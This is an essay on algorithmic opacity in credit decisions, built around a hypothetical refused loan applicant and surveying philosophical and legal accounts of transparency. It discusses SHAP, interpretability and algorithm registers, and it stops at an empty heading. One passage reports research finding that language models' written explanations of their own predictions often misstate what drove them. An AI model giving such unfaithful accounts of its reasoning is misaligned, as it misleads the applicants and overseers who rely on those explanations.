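# Kinds of algorithmic opacity, and which kind mechanistic interpretability could remove

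## What it means to call an algorithm opaque

Algorithmic opacity means that a particular person or group does not know how or why a computer system produced its output. Transparency is the absence of opacity. The subject grew out of the philosophy of computer simulation and social research on software that scores and sorts people. Lending is one of its standard cases. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms reported already using artificial intelligence (AI).

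Opacity is a relation between an algorithm and a person, who at a given time does not know something about it. The usual image of a black box that nobody can see into is misleading, because usually somebody can. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes many credit models as black boxes for loan applicants in particular, because the models are complex or proprietary. A court order could force a lender to disclose a proprietary model, but it would not make the model less complex. More detailed schemes also treat opacity as relative to a person and a time. The sociologist Jenna Burrell separates opacity that comes from secrecy, from lack of expertise and from scale, and the philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three forms of transparency.

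### One refused applicant

A hypothetical bank decides whether to lend using a scorecard, a credit model that adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about the applicant and compares the total with a cutoff. Every applicant starts with 500 points. An income above 30,000 adds 60, and each year at the current address adds 10, up to 50. A missed payment on the credit record subtracts 80. The bank lends to applicants who score 560 or more.

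The applicant earns 34,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 500 + 60 + 20 − 80 = 500, and the bank refuses her. But suppose she paid on time and the record is wrong. Her correct score would then be 580, and under the bank's own rule she should get the loan.

The bank knows the whole rule and every entry in the applicant's file, but not that one entry is false. The applicant knows that she paid, but may not know the rule or that the entry exists. They could correct the decision only by combining what they know. An outside expert with the scorecard and the file could redo the sum in a minute and see that the 80 points decided the outcome. Without those documents, the expert could not explain the decision any better than the applicant could.

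With them, the expert might also notice that the years at the address never change an outcome, which is not obvious from the points. Anyone with an income above 30,000 and a clean record already has 560 points, while anyone with a lower income can reach at most 550, and anyone with a missed payment at most 530. So if a clerk told the applicant to stay at the same address for three more years and try again, the advice would not help.

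### Opaque to whom, and when

The most cited definition comes from Humphreys (2008), who examined what is new about scientific research in which a computer carries out more steps than any person can check. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the agent, given its nature, could never know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and even on the reader. For example, one mathematician may need a certain step to accept a proof, while another finds the same step too trivial to count.

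Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applied the definition to machine learning. He argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person, and that the remedy depends on what that person doesn't know. Knowledge that helps one person may therefore not help another. His example is a bank, with roles taken from *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues. A teller has to know the date format for birthdays to operate the system. The back-office employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner from the regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and an engineer who had to fix that fault would need to know which internal variables produce it. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and, as Tomsett and colleagues add, what she could challenge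 or change.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reach a similar conclusion by considering disclosure. They reject the choice between publishing everything about a model and publishing nothing, because applicants, the general public and a lender's competitors would each use the information differently.

The definition also makes opacity depend on time. The scorecard is opaque to the applicant on the day of the refusal. It stops being opaque to her if the bank sends her the points table and her file a week later, though the scorecard hasn't changed. A restatement on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds a deadline, so that a process has Humphreys's kind of opacity when the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey its steps in time. That wording covers a bank manager but not the applicant, who is neither making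 the decision nor responsible for it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that people, Humphreys included, often call simulations opaque without saying to whom, and suggests that they mean opaque to a human of average ability. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* treats opacity as relative both to an individual's knowledge and interests and to the amount and complexity of information that human beings can process. On this view, "This network is opaque" still describes a relation, but to human beings in general rather than to an individual such as the applicant.

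Beisbart's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Humphreys's definition depends on the word "relevant" but leaves it vague. The scorecard's address rule added 20 points to the applicant's total but can never change a decision, so it is unclear whether the scorecard is opaque to someone who knows every rule except that one. Beisbart objects that if relevance depends on what the person wants to know, a process stops being opaque to anyone who does not care about it. He prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. Unlike Humphreys's all-or-nothing test, this definition allows comparisons (the scorecard is a little opaque, a large neural network very opaque), but it no longer refers to a particular person, such as the applicant. It seems possible to keep both the degrees and the person, so long as whoever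 calls a method opaque says what that person is trying to find out.

### What training leaves behind

Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that predicts default, meaning failure to repay. Engineers design the network's structure, but nobody writes its rules. The facts in the file enter as numbers, and each layer of simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the network's million weights, which start at arbitrary values. A program runs the network on past borrowers whose outcomes the bank already knows, measures the error in each prediction, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained model is the structure together with its final weights.

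The procedure that a trained model follows, its learned algorithm, is distinct from the training procedure that produced it. An engineer may know the training procedure thoroughly and still have little idea of the learned algorithm. According to Zednik, developers choose the type of system, the learning method and the data, but typically not the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

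The network refuses the applicant as well. The bank can print out all million weights and retrace every multiplication that led from her file to the prediction, so in one sense nothing is hidden from it. But the printout does not show how the missed payment affected the prediction. Studying the weights for longer would not help much, because, as Zednik warns, networks often learn representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights. An outside expert with full access starts from the same printout, perhaps with better tools. The applicant still knows only that she paid and the bank refused her, so she cannot tell the network from the scorecard.

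Tomsett and colleagues note that a network's weights change only on retraining, so even deleting a past borrower's data leaves the existing model unchanged. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's summary of its meetings with 13 banks, reports that none of them let a model keep learning after deployment. If the bank keeps a copy of the network that refused the applicant in March, an expert can still examine it in June. But the bank may not have a copy if another company supplied the model. In the Bank of England survey, a third of all AI uses were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022.

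In *AI's impact on banking*, which covers the same workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) found that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees (branching sequences of tests on the facts in a file) for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. They caution against generalising from so small a sample. A few of the banks seemed to lack full transparency about the internal processes of some of their models. The ECB summary mentions banks that could name the risk drivers behind an output but not the detailed decision process, so they knew which facts counted but not how the system combined them.

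### Looking inside and explaining from outside

Mechanistic interpretability is one way to get from a million numbers to something a person can use. Researchers study a trained network's weights, and the activity they produce as the network processes a file, to try to find the parts and interactions that cause its outputs.

The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces after the fact, usually from inputs and outputs alone. For example, someone could delete the missed payment from the applicant's file and submit the file again. If the predicted risk drops below the bank's limit, they know that the missed payment made the difference for this file, but they still don't know how the network weighed it against her income.

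A scorecard needs neither route, since anyone can read the influence of each fact straight off the points. For complex models, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) lists SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) among the post-hoc methods that lenders commonly adopt. SHAP splits one prediction into contributions from each fact, so that they add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, give the example of an applicant, Alice, whom a model scores at 720 where the average is 650:

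| Fact about Alice | Contribution |
|---|---|
| High annual income | +30 |
| No late payments | +25 |
| Low debt relative to income | +20 |
| Long credit history | +10 |
| Recently opened account | −10 |
| Heavy use of available credit | −5 |
| Total | +70 |

This looks just like a scorecard, which makes it easy to misread. A scorecard's points are the rule itself and apply to every applicant, whereas Alice's 25 points for prompt payment apply only to her file. Changing any one entry in that file could in principle shift the points for all the others. The figures also depend on which past applicants the analyst picks as the comparison group. Bauer and colleagues warn that a bank could pick a group that makes a sensitive fact, such as gender, appear to matter less than it does.

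Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did. The resubmission test is faithful because the second prediction comes from the model itself, but it covers only one change to one file. A SHAP table covers more, but it only approximates the model's behavior. Inspecting the network can also produce an unfaithful explanation, because a researcher can misread what a part of it does.

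### When a language model reads the file

In the last version of the story, the bank gives the file to a large language model, a neural network with billions of weights trained on text, and asks whether to lend. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, ran a trial of this kind using public loan records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. In their prompt, they listed the borrower's details and asked for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation.

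Unlike the scorecard and the network, the language model gives the applicant a written explanation. It might recommend refusal and write that a missed payment and a short time at the address make the loan risky. This explanation may accurately report what drove the output, or it may just be the sort of thing people write about risky loans. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it arrived at that prediction. On this view, the explanation is another output that somebody has to check, like the recommendation itself.

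*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correctly report how facts affect their predictions. It used four small open models and three sets of financial data, one of them on loan repayment. Each model was asked whether a given fact would push the outcome up, down or neither way, and its answer was compared with the fact's effect on its predictions as measured by SHAP. The two agreed for between 25% and 57% of the facts on average, depending on the model and the prompt, where guessing would give 33%. The models had between three and nine billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems probably have. The questions were about a fact's effect in general, not in one applicant's file, and SHAP is itself a post-hoc approximation. The result is a good reason not to take models' stated reasons on trust, but it doesn't show how often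 the best current models misstate theirs.

None of the 13 banks that met the ECB in 2025 used generative AI for credit scoring, so this case was hypothetical for them too. They cited development time, expense and trustworthiness as reasons.

If the bank rented such a model from an outside provider, it could know less about it than about its own network, because it would have the file, its prompt and the reply, but not the weights. An outside expert could inspect the model only if the provider had published the weights or granted access, and would otherwise have to test it from outside. The applicant could easily read the letter she received but could not tell whether it was faithful, and she might not notice that the system was opaque to her.

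### Two questions

It is easy to confuse the question of what anyone can make transparent about a system, to whom, and by what means, with the question of what someone needs to know after a lender or a public agency has turned them down.

The applicant's case shows how they differ. Suppose researchers recovered the network's learned algorithm completely. The bank would understand its model but would still refuse her, because the mistake is in her file. Or suppose the language model's letter is unfaithful but happens to mention a missed payment. She would spot the error immediately. But if she had the record corrected and the bank refused her again, the letter would not help, and she would have to ask what had actually caused the output.

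## The view that opacity is mostly secrecy and lack of expertise

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) describes three kinds of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. Opacity by secrecy occurs when a company or a state knows how its system works and keeps that information secret. Opacity by lack of expertise occurs because reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so most people could do little with the code even if they had it. Burrell focuses on the third kind, opacity by scale, which remains even when experts have full access, and she treats the other two fairly briefly.

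Other writers hold that secrecy and lack of expertise matter most, and much supports their view. Many systems that decide about people are simple. The scorecard from the earlier example is short, and it is opaque to the applicant only because the bank keeps the points table and her file secret. When a system is complex, secrecy is still the first obstacle, because outsiders can't study a network they don't have access to. Even a bank that can't follow its own network knows plenty that the applicant doesn't, including how often the network is wrong and what her file contains. A copy of that file would be enough to show her that it falsely records a missed payment.

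### Pasquale on why firms keep secrets

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes three ways firms keep outsiders from understanding them. Real secrecy is a barrier, such as a lock or password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep quiet, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal customers' balances. Firms resort to obfuscation when secrecy has failed, for example by answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale calls the result of all three "opacity", which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

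In an endnote, Pasquale adds, following G. K. Chesterton, that whatever is beyond remedy is a mystery, so all opacity is remediable by definition. That is a sensible way to direct reformers' attention, but it isn't evidence that secrecy is the main obstacle. Pasquale himself blames scale as well as secrecy for the difficulty of understanding how Google, Twitter and Facebook work. In its treatment of finance, *The Black Box Society* also distinguishes obfuscation that serves illegality from opacity that results from complexity.

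Firms usually say that they keep their methods secret to protect intellectual property. Pasquale suspects that they are also hiding from regulators, and asks whether financiers "keep their doings opaque on purpose" to avoid or confound regulation. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had argued that nobody, including regulators, could get more than a glimpse of how modern finance works, which seemed a reason not to regulate it. That reason disappears if firms create the ignorance themselves. In a 2015 talk quoted in the blog post *Algorithmic power*, Pasquale applied the same worry to decisions about credit and jobs, where a firm can easily evade laws on discrimination and fair procedure if nobody can inspect its decisions.

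Pasquale shows that firms have a motive to hide their algorithms from regulators and the legal means to do it. It is harder to establish how often this is their real reason for secrecy, because the same secrecy would hide much of the evidence. But the remedy may not depend on the motive, since an order to disclose works the same way whether a bank fears its competitors or its regulator.

### Kroll on why no system is wholly inscrutable

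In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, even one that learned its behavior from data. People built or bought the system for a purpose and judged that it worked well enough to use, and an outsider can ask for their reasons and check them. If the bank's managers say that nobody understands their network, a regulator can still ask what they wanted it to predict, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they tested it before they let it refuse anyone.

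Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system, which he calls intensional and extensional. Intensional understanding starts from the design, including the goals, written requirements, specification and tests. Extensional understanding starts from behavior and involves measuring the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards. Someone who cannot get the design records can often still take these measurements. If there are no records because the bank simply ran a learning method on its data and used the result, Kroll calls that "malpractice". The bank could have built a system it could account for and chose not to. A post for the LSE Media Policy Project (2016) argues similarly that even when no one can understand an algorithm, people can inspect its input data, limit where an institution uses it, and insist on outputs that do not fall more heavily on some groups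 than on others.

This is a strong answer to an institution that pleads ignorance, but it does less to explain a particular output. The bank may have excellent evidence that its network predicts default better than the scorecard did and still not know why the network refused this applicant. Kroll's boldest claim, that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism, is also in tension with his own remark that learned systems are generally difficult to understand at that level. He seems to think that mechanism is the wrong thing to ask about, because the decision to use the system is what needs defending. Burrell asks instead whether anyone can follow what the system does, and a good test record doesn't answer that.

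### Ways past secrecy and lack of training

The most direct remedy is for a legislature or regulator to order the operator to disclose its code, its data or a description of the system, either to the public or to an official body. This would work immediately for the scorecard. For larger systems, Pasquale expects firms to respond by making their affairs more complicated, as financiers have done, and he wants regulators to limit complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He suggests that transactions nobody can explain to an outsider may be too complex to allow.

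Kroll doubts that code is the right thing to demand, and calls disclosing it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. For example, the code of the bank's network might reveal little about its lending, because what the network has learned is in the weights. An order that also covered the design records and test results would reveal more.

Firms can comply with an order and still tell the public little. The Australian government requires many of its agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI. Researchers led from the University of Sydney checked these statements for ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. They found that the statements were often hard to locate and varied greatly in detail, and that some did not meet the government's own standard. They found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, though the responsible agency considered those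 bodies exempt.

Burrell points to Pasquale's suggestion of a trusted auditor for cases where publication would do damage. The auditor examines the system, keeps its details secret and reports only the findings. The bank would give the auditor the network, the training data and the records of past decisions without revealing them to competitors. But the applicant would have to trust the auditor's findings, and an auditor who checked only whether the network followed the bank's policy would miss the false entry in her file. Pasquale treats review by independent experts as a first stage and wants the information to become part of a public record over the following years and decades.

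An outside tester doesn't need permission to see the code. Suppose she could send the bank any number of made-up applications and see only whether it accepted or refused each one. With the scorecard, she would soon discover that only income and missed payments decide the outcome, but she would never learn that the bank also awards points for years at an address. A network that took 30 yes-or-no facts about each person would be harder to test, because there would be more than a billion possible applications and she could try only a sample. She might also need the bank's cooperation, since sending false applications to a real lender can be illegal.

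Audits can also use real cases. Kroll's example is the news organisation ProPublica's review of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll explains that this follows mathematically when the two groups have different arrest rates and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone. The audit revealed a previously unobserved consequence of the design without having to reconstruct how the software computed any one person's score.

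Lack of expertise calls for different remedies. Burrell discusses education, including teaching people in general to think about problems as a programmer would. This could help the public debate over time, but it does nothing for an adult who received a refusal yesterday. An expert intermediary, such as a journalist, a consumer group or a legal adviser, can act sooner by reading the material on her behalf. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research holding that disclosure leads to accountability only if an audience can interpret it and act on it. But the intermediary also needs access to the material, so this remedy usually has to wait until somebody has dealt with secrecy.

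### The fear of gaming

Operators often defend secrecy by arguing that people who knew the rules would game them, changing how they look to the system without changing what the operator wants to measure. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists gaming among its reasons for withholding information, along with harm to law enforcement and to commercial interests. Even Pasquale accepts that terrorists should not know exactly what security officials are looking for.

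Burrell takes the defence seriously, and notes that systems against spam, scams and fraud stay opaque in order to work. If a spam filter gives heavy weight to the word "guarantee", a spammer who knows this can misspell it. But Burrell also mentions an open-source alternative, SpamAssassin, whose code anyone can read, including spammers. It adds points for each suspicious trait and marks a message as spam above a threshold. Each installation can also learn from its own users' mail, and what it learns is not in the public code. So a filter can still work when its rules are public, but the example doesn't show that it would still work if what it had learned were published too.

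Secrecy is harder to defend for credit than for spam. Kroll imagines a lending model that has learned to favor well-dressed borrowers because good clothes go with high incomes. Anyone who found this out could borrow a suit. Kroll concludes that the lender should have rejected the model during testing, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. If a lender's rules are easy to game, the fault may lie with the rules. An applicant who learned how the scorecard works could start paying her bills on time, which the bank wants. She could also lie about her income, but the bank can ask for payslips.

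The defence is stronger for fraud detection, because someone who learns that a bank checks transfers above a certain size will send smaller ones. But a persistent cheat can still learn a good deal about the checks by trial and error, as an outside tester would. The risk of gaming does not in either case justify excluding an auditor who keeps the details secret.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

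Most of these remedies assume that people who can see into a system will understand it and can then hold its operator to account. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), dispute both steps. Drawing on research into how people learn, they argue that we come to understand complicated systems by interacting with them and watching how they respond to their surroundings, and that looking at the parts is often not enough. Disclosed code may also soon be out of date, because the operator can change the system. Full disclosure can hide an important page among thousands of others. And exposure may have no effect on a business that can tolerate it. Their example is the data broker industry, which collects and sells personal information and has so far outlasted calls for transparency.

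They also object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. They propose looking across a system instead of inside it, by examining the code together with the people, rules and institutions around it. For the applicant, that would include things outside the model that affect whether she gets the loan, such as the company that supplied the false entry, the clerk who gave her useless advice and any procedure for correcting a record.

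Ananny and Crawford's arguments count against relying on disclosure alone. They accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, whereas Kroll denies that disclosing code is necessary even for understanding. The COMPAS audit supports Kroll on patterns across groups, though it could not have shown how the system arrived at one person's score. Some of the problems Ananny and Crawford describe aren't opacity. If a regulator knows exactly what a lender is doing and fails to act, more knowledge won't help. Kroll calls this another kind of inscrutability, but "inaction" seems a clearer term.

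### What public registers contain

Governments have tried disclosure on a large scale through algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems their agencies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020. These registers cover public bodies, so they might help someone who was refused a benefit but not someone who was refused a bank loan. The Dutch government says its national register gives visitors insight into how impactful algorithms work.

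*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined 8,368 register entries covering 72 countries. On average, agencies had filled in over 99% of the available fields in the 133 British entries and about 84% in the 1,507 Dutch ones. The United States had the broadest set of fields and the lowest completion rate, at 55%. A field counted as complete if it contained anything, so these figures don't measure whether the content is accurate or useful.

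The Dutch register was worse a few years earlier. In a Leiden University thesis from 2022–23, Janssen found that 54% of its values were empty and that a third of the entries used language too difficult for the average citizen. The two studies measured completeness differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A typical entry names the system and the organisation responsible for it, and usually adds a description, the type of technology and whether the system is in use. Das and Guha sorted the registers' questions under 23 shared headings and found that few registers had fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, though their sorting may miss details that an agency gives elsewhere in an entry. The American inventory has a field on appeals, but agencies often leave it blank. According to Peljto and colleagues, the Dutch publication standard has no separate field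 for training data. A person refused a benefit could therefore learn from a register that an algorithm exists and whom to write to, but not how it assessed her case.

She might also look for the system and not find it. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by December 2025 British departments had published records for every tool they had identified as in scope by March 2025, and calls the result a "full picture" of central government services. The exercise excluded arm's-length public bodies, although *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) says that reporting became mandatory for them too in 2025. Das and Guha could match only six of the 135 British entries in a separate European collection to the British register. Different definitions and naming may explain much of the gap, and Das and Guha advise against treating any register as a complete list.

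Registers can also omit systems deliberately or because of how they define AI. Peljto and colleagues cite critics who found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. If a register adopts the European Union's legal definition of AI, and officials read that definition as excluding rule-based automation, the register would leave out an eligibility test as simple as the scorecard, even if the test turned down many people.

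The best evidence on whether anyone uses these registers comes from the Netherlands. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from public agencies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and analysed 33 policy documents. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful. Peljto and colleagues report from the same research that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

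Nieuwenhuizen did find a benefit inside the agencies, because civil servants completing an entry have to consider whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they are managing its risks. Kroll wants operators to answer much the same questions. Answering them can lead an agency to reconsider a system even if the public never reads the entry.

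## The view that opacity comes from scale and human limits

Disclosure and education do little to reduce opacity by scale, which Burrell attributes to a mismatch between how learning methods work and how people reason. A learning method optimizes at once over many dimensions, the quantities a model uses, and keeps whichever combination of weights gives the fewest errors. People reason about a few things at a time and want each to mean something.

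The code that trained the bank's network may be short and readable, but the network also depends on data about thousands of past borrowers, more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

### Two small models taken apart

Burrell examines two models small enough to inspect. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of each pixel in a small image, passes these numbers through one hidden layer (the units between input and output) and picks a digit from 0 to 9. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would probably mention its two closed loops, and for a 7, its horizontal bar. Burrell displays the pattern of pixels that each hidden unit responds to. These patterns do not correspond to strokes that a person would name, yet the network uses them to tell the digits apart.

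The other is a spam filter that scores emails using a weight for each word, so anyone can look up a word's influence. "Click" and "guarantee" count heavily towards spam, as expected, but so does "our". The filter also ignores word order. A human reader recognises the Nigerian advance-fee scam from its story, in which a stranger with a fortune needs help moving it, but the filter has no weight for any part of that story. A list of word weights would explain the filter's verdict accurately but still leave most people dissatisfied.

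Neither the network nor the filter is large by current standards, so scale alone doesn't explain the opacity Burrell found. The network is hard to understand because its parts have no names in human language, and the filter because it combines ordinary words in a way no person would. Size makes both problems worse, and Burrell expects commercial systems to have more features than anyone can grasp.

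### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys arrived at a similar idea from computer simulation. He thought that two critics who held that simulations raise few new philosophical problems had missed what computers changed. In the 1940s, researchers began to run Monte Carlo methods, which calculate with random numbers, on electronic computers. For the first time, scientists could automate the route from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to them. People now have to evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

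His two definitions describe one part of that predicament. A process is epistemically opaque "relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if knowing all of those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X". Kathleen Creel objects that these definitions do not distinguish between the different things X might fail to know.

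Opacity is defined "relative to a cognitive agent", so it depends on who is asking, as with the applicant and the bank. The second definition includes the words "given the nature of X", so it concerns what X could ever know rather than what X happens to know, which is why it doesn't mention a time. If no human could know every relevant step in a simulation, the simulation would be essentially opaque to all of us, however much was disclosed.

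Much then depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several readings. On a logical reading, almost nothing would be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person checking a trillion steps. A metaphysical reading needs an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. A physical reading depends on which physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if people with finite time, space and minds cannot justify its relevant steps. This fits Humphreys's insistence on what scientists can do in practice, since a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting even if it could predict the weather in principle.

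Durán and Formanek also replace "know" with a more definite condition. They treat a computation as a justification, a long argument from assumptions to a result. It is opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them, meaning check them all in a finite time. People may count a familiar group of steps as one. For example, an engineer who knows how a processor's circuits add numbers needn't check each addition again, and could fully justify a program that only prints "hello world". A climate simulation has far too many steps for anyone to justify it fully this way.

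### Whether this opacity is permanent

Humphreys himself describes a way to remove "essential" opacity. Some equations have an analytic solution, a formula that gives the answer directly, and a computer has to work through the rest step by step. If mathematicians found new functions that solved one of the intractable equations, he says, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Scientists would have replaced an opaque process with a transparent one that answers the same question, without any change in human nature.

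San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, works through such a replacement. A pendulum of length L swings at an angle θ from the vertical, and g is the strength of gravity. Its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

He treats this as an equation that needs a computer simulation. But when the angle is small, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and a physicist can write

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0

Replacing sin θ with θ in the pendulum equation gives the solution that students learn: θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. At 10 degrees, θ exceeds sin θ by about 0.5%. At 60 degrees, it exceeds it by about 21%, and the formula is no longer a good approximation.

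San Pedro concludes that opacity comes in degrees, and that expert knowledge can lower it and sometimes remove it. A person's knowledge can improve, different people have different capacities, and some processes are further beyond a given person than others. On his reading, essential opacity sets the minimum that a particular agent can reach. He answers the objection that the small-angle formula is no longer a computer simulation by saying that simulation in a broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model. He also concedes that the expert's simplification may itself be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved from the simulation to the simplification.

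The example is better evidence that opacity comes in degrees than that it can be removed. The formula is unreliable for a pendulum swinging at 60 degrees, so the original simulation is as hard to survey as ever. Similarly, a bank might find that a scorecard agrees with its network about nearly every applicant with a clean record, but still learn little about how the network treats applicants with a missed payment. The pendulum is also an odd choice, because mathematicians solved its full equation in the nineteenth century using elliptic functions. Something like the discovery Humphreys imagined has already happened, though most people would find the exact solution harder to read than a plot from a simulation.

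Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that human limits cannot explain all opacity, because some opacity neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes with them. A missing record seems to fit this description. If the bank never stored the order in which its network saw past borrowers, greater intelligence would not help an examiner recover it. Humphreys's basic definition covers this case because it requires only that the agent does not know, whatever the reason. But the case counts against attributing opacity to the agent's nature by default.

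Boge and Grünke, in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, separate fundamental opacity from contingent kinds, which people might overcome. According to Beisbart, they define the fundamental kind by generalising over agents instead of picking one. They identify one contingent kind in particle physicists' simulations and another in their machine learning. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, sets aside whether such opacity comes from physical reality or from a judgment that checking would cost too much, though for a bank, cost is often the more likely reason.

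The computer scientist Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, raises a more practical doubt. He blames opacity on poor engineering and argues that software built from well-separated modules is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that modules work by hiding details from the programmer, so even good engineering creates some opacity. Newman's argument is even weaker for a neural network, because its algorithm is learned, so no programmer divides it into modules.

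### Trusting what nobody can survey

If scientists cannot check a simulation, it is unclear why they should believe it. Durán and Formanek answer with a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck, and the drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

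They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that survive when researchers change the structure of the model.
- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked before.
- Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

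Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One tracked simulated individuals with realistic households and contacts. The other divided the population into regions linked by travel and assumed people mixed evenly within each. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted it would reach 5% to 10% more of the population. Agreement between such different models is a reason to believe the timing, but the total calls for more caution because they differed on it.

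The theory requires each source of evidence to be reliable itself, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain ends. Beisbart adds that they overlook the difference between showing that results match the world and showing that the computer calculated correctly. Validation can do the first, but the opacity they define concerns the second.

Reliability can substitute for transparency when someone is deciding whether to believe an output. A bank manager who has tested the network on thousands of past borrowers can reasonably trust its predictions without understanding how it reached them. But reliability describes the process across many cases. If the network is right about 95% of borrowers, its track record does not show which 5% it gets wrong.

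### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart thinks that definitions in terms of steps miss part of what people mean by opacity. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation but may still not understand it. For example, she knows that a certain variable rose above 1 at one step, and she knows the values that it and two other variables had at the step before. But she may not see that those earlier values are the reason for the rise, or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had been different.

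On his account, understanding an outcome includes being able to work out how it would change under slightly different conditions. His real-world example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted the global sea level would rise 0.44 meters between 1990 and 2100. The scientists knew the equations, the starting conditions and the evidence that the program worked, so in one sense they could explain the figure. But they could not easily have said how much the sea level would rise if the model had treated clouds differently.

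They could run the model again with the clouds changed. Beisbart replies that this is slow (one simulated month took about four hours on one processor, even at low resolution) and that people who learn from repeated runs usually get a sense of the direction of an effect but not its size. His reply is weaker for credit scoring, because the bank's network returns a prediction in a fraction of a second. An analyst could resubmit the applicant's file with a thousand small changes in a morning, though she would still have to find a pattern in the predictions. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer together should count as a single knower. If they should, the analyst would be in a better position than Susan.

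### How a network learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity in learned models. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. He holds that reducing one need not reduce the other. A bank could log every change to every weight during training and still not know how a missed payment affects the finished network's output. If it bought a ten-line decision tree from a supplier who kept no records, its staff could read the tree without knowing how the supplier arrived at it.

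Boge connects what-opacity to the lack of meaning in a network's weights. In a physicist's equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one number stands for the friction, and a physicist who changes it knows what she is changing. Nobody assigns a meaning like this to a weight in a network. The inputs and the output have meanings because people chose them, but training adjusts everything in between only to reduce the error.

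Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, draws a distinction similar to Boge's but does not treat the two distinctions as identical. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. Boge claims that only deep networks are what-opaque, whereas Søgaard finds inference-opacity in several other kinds of learned model.

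### Adding one property at a time

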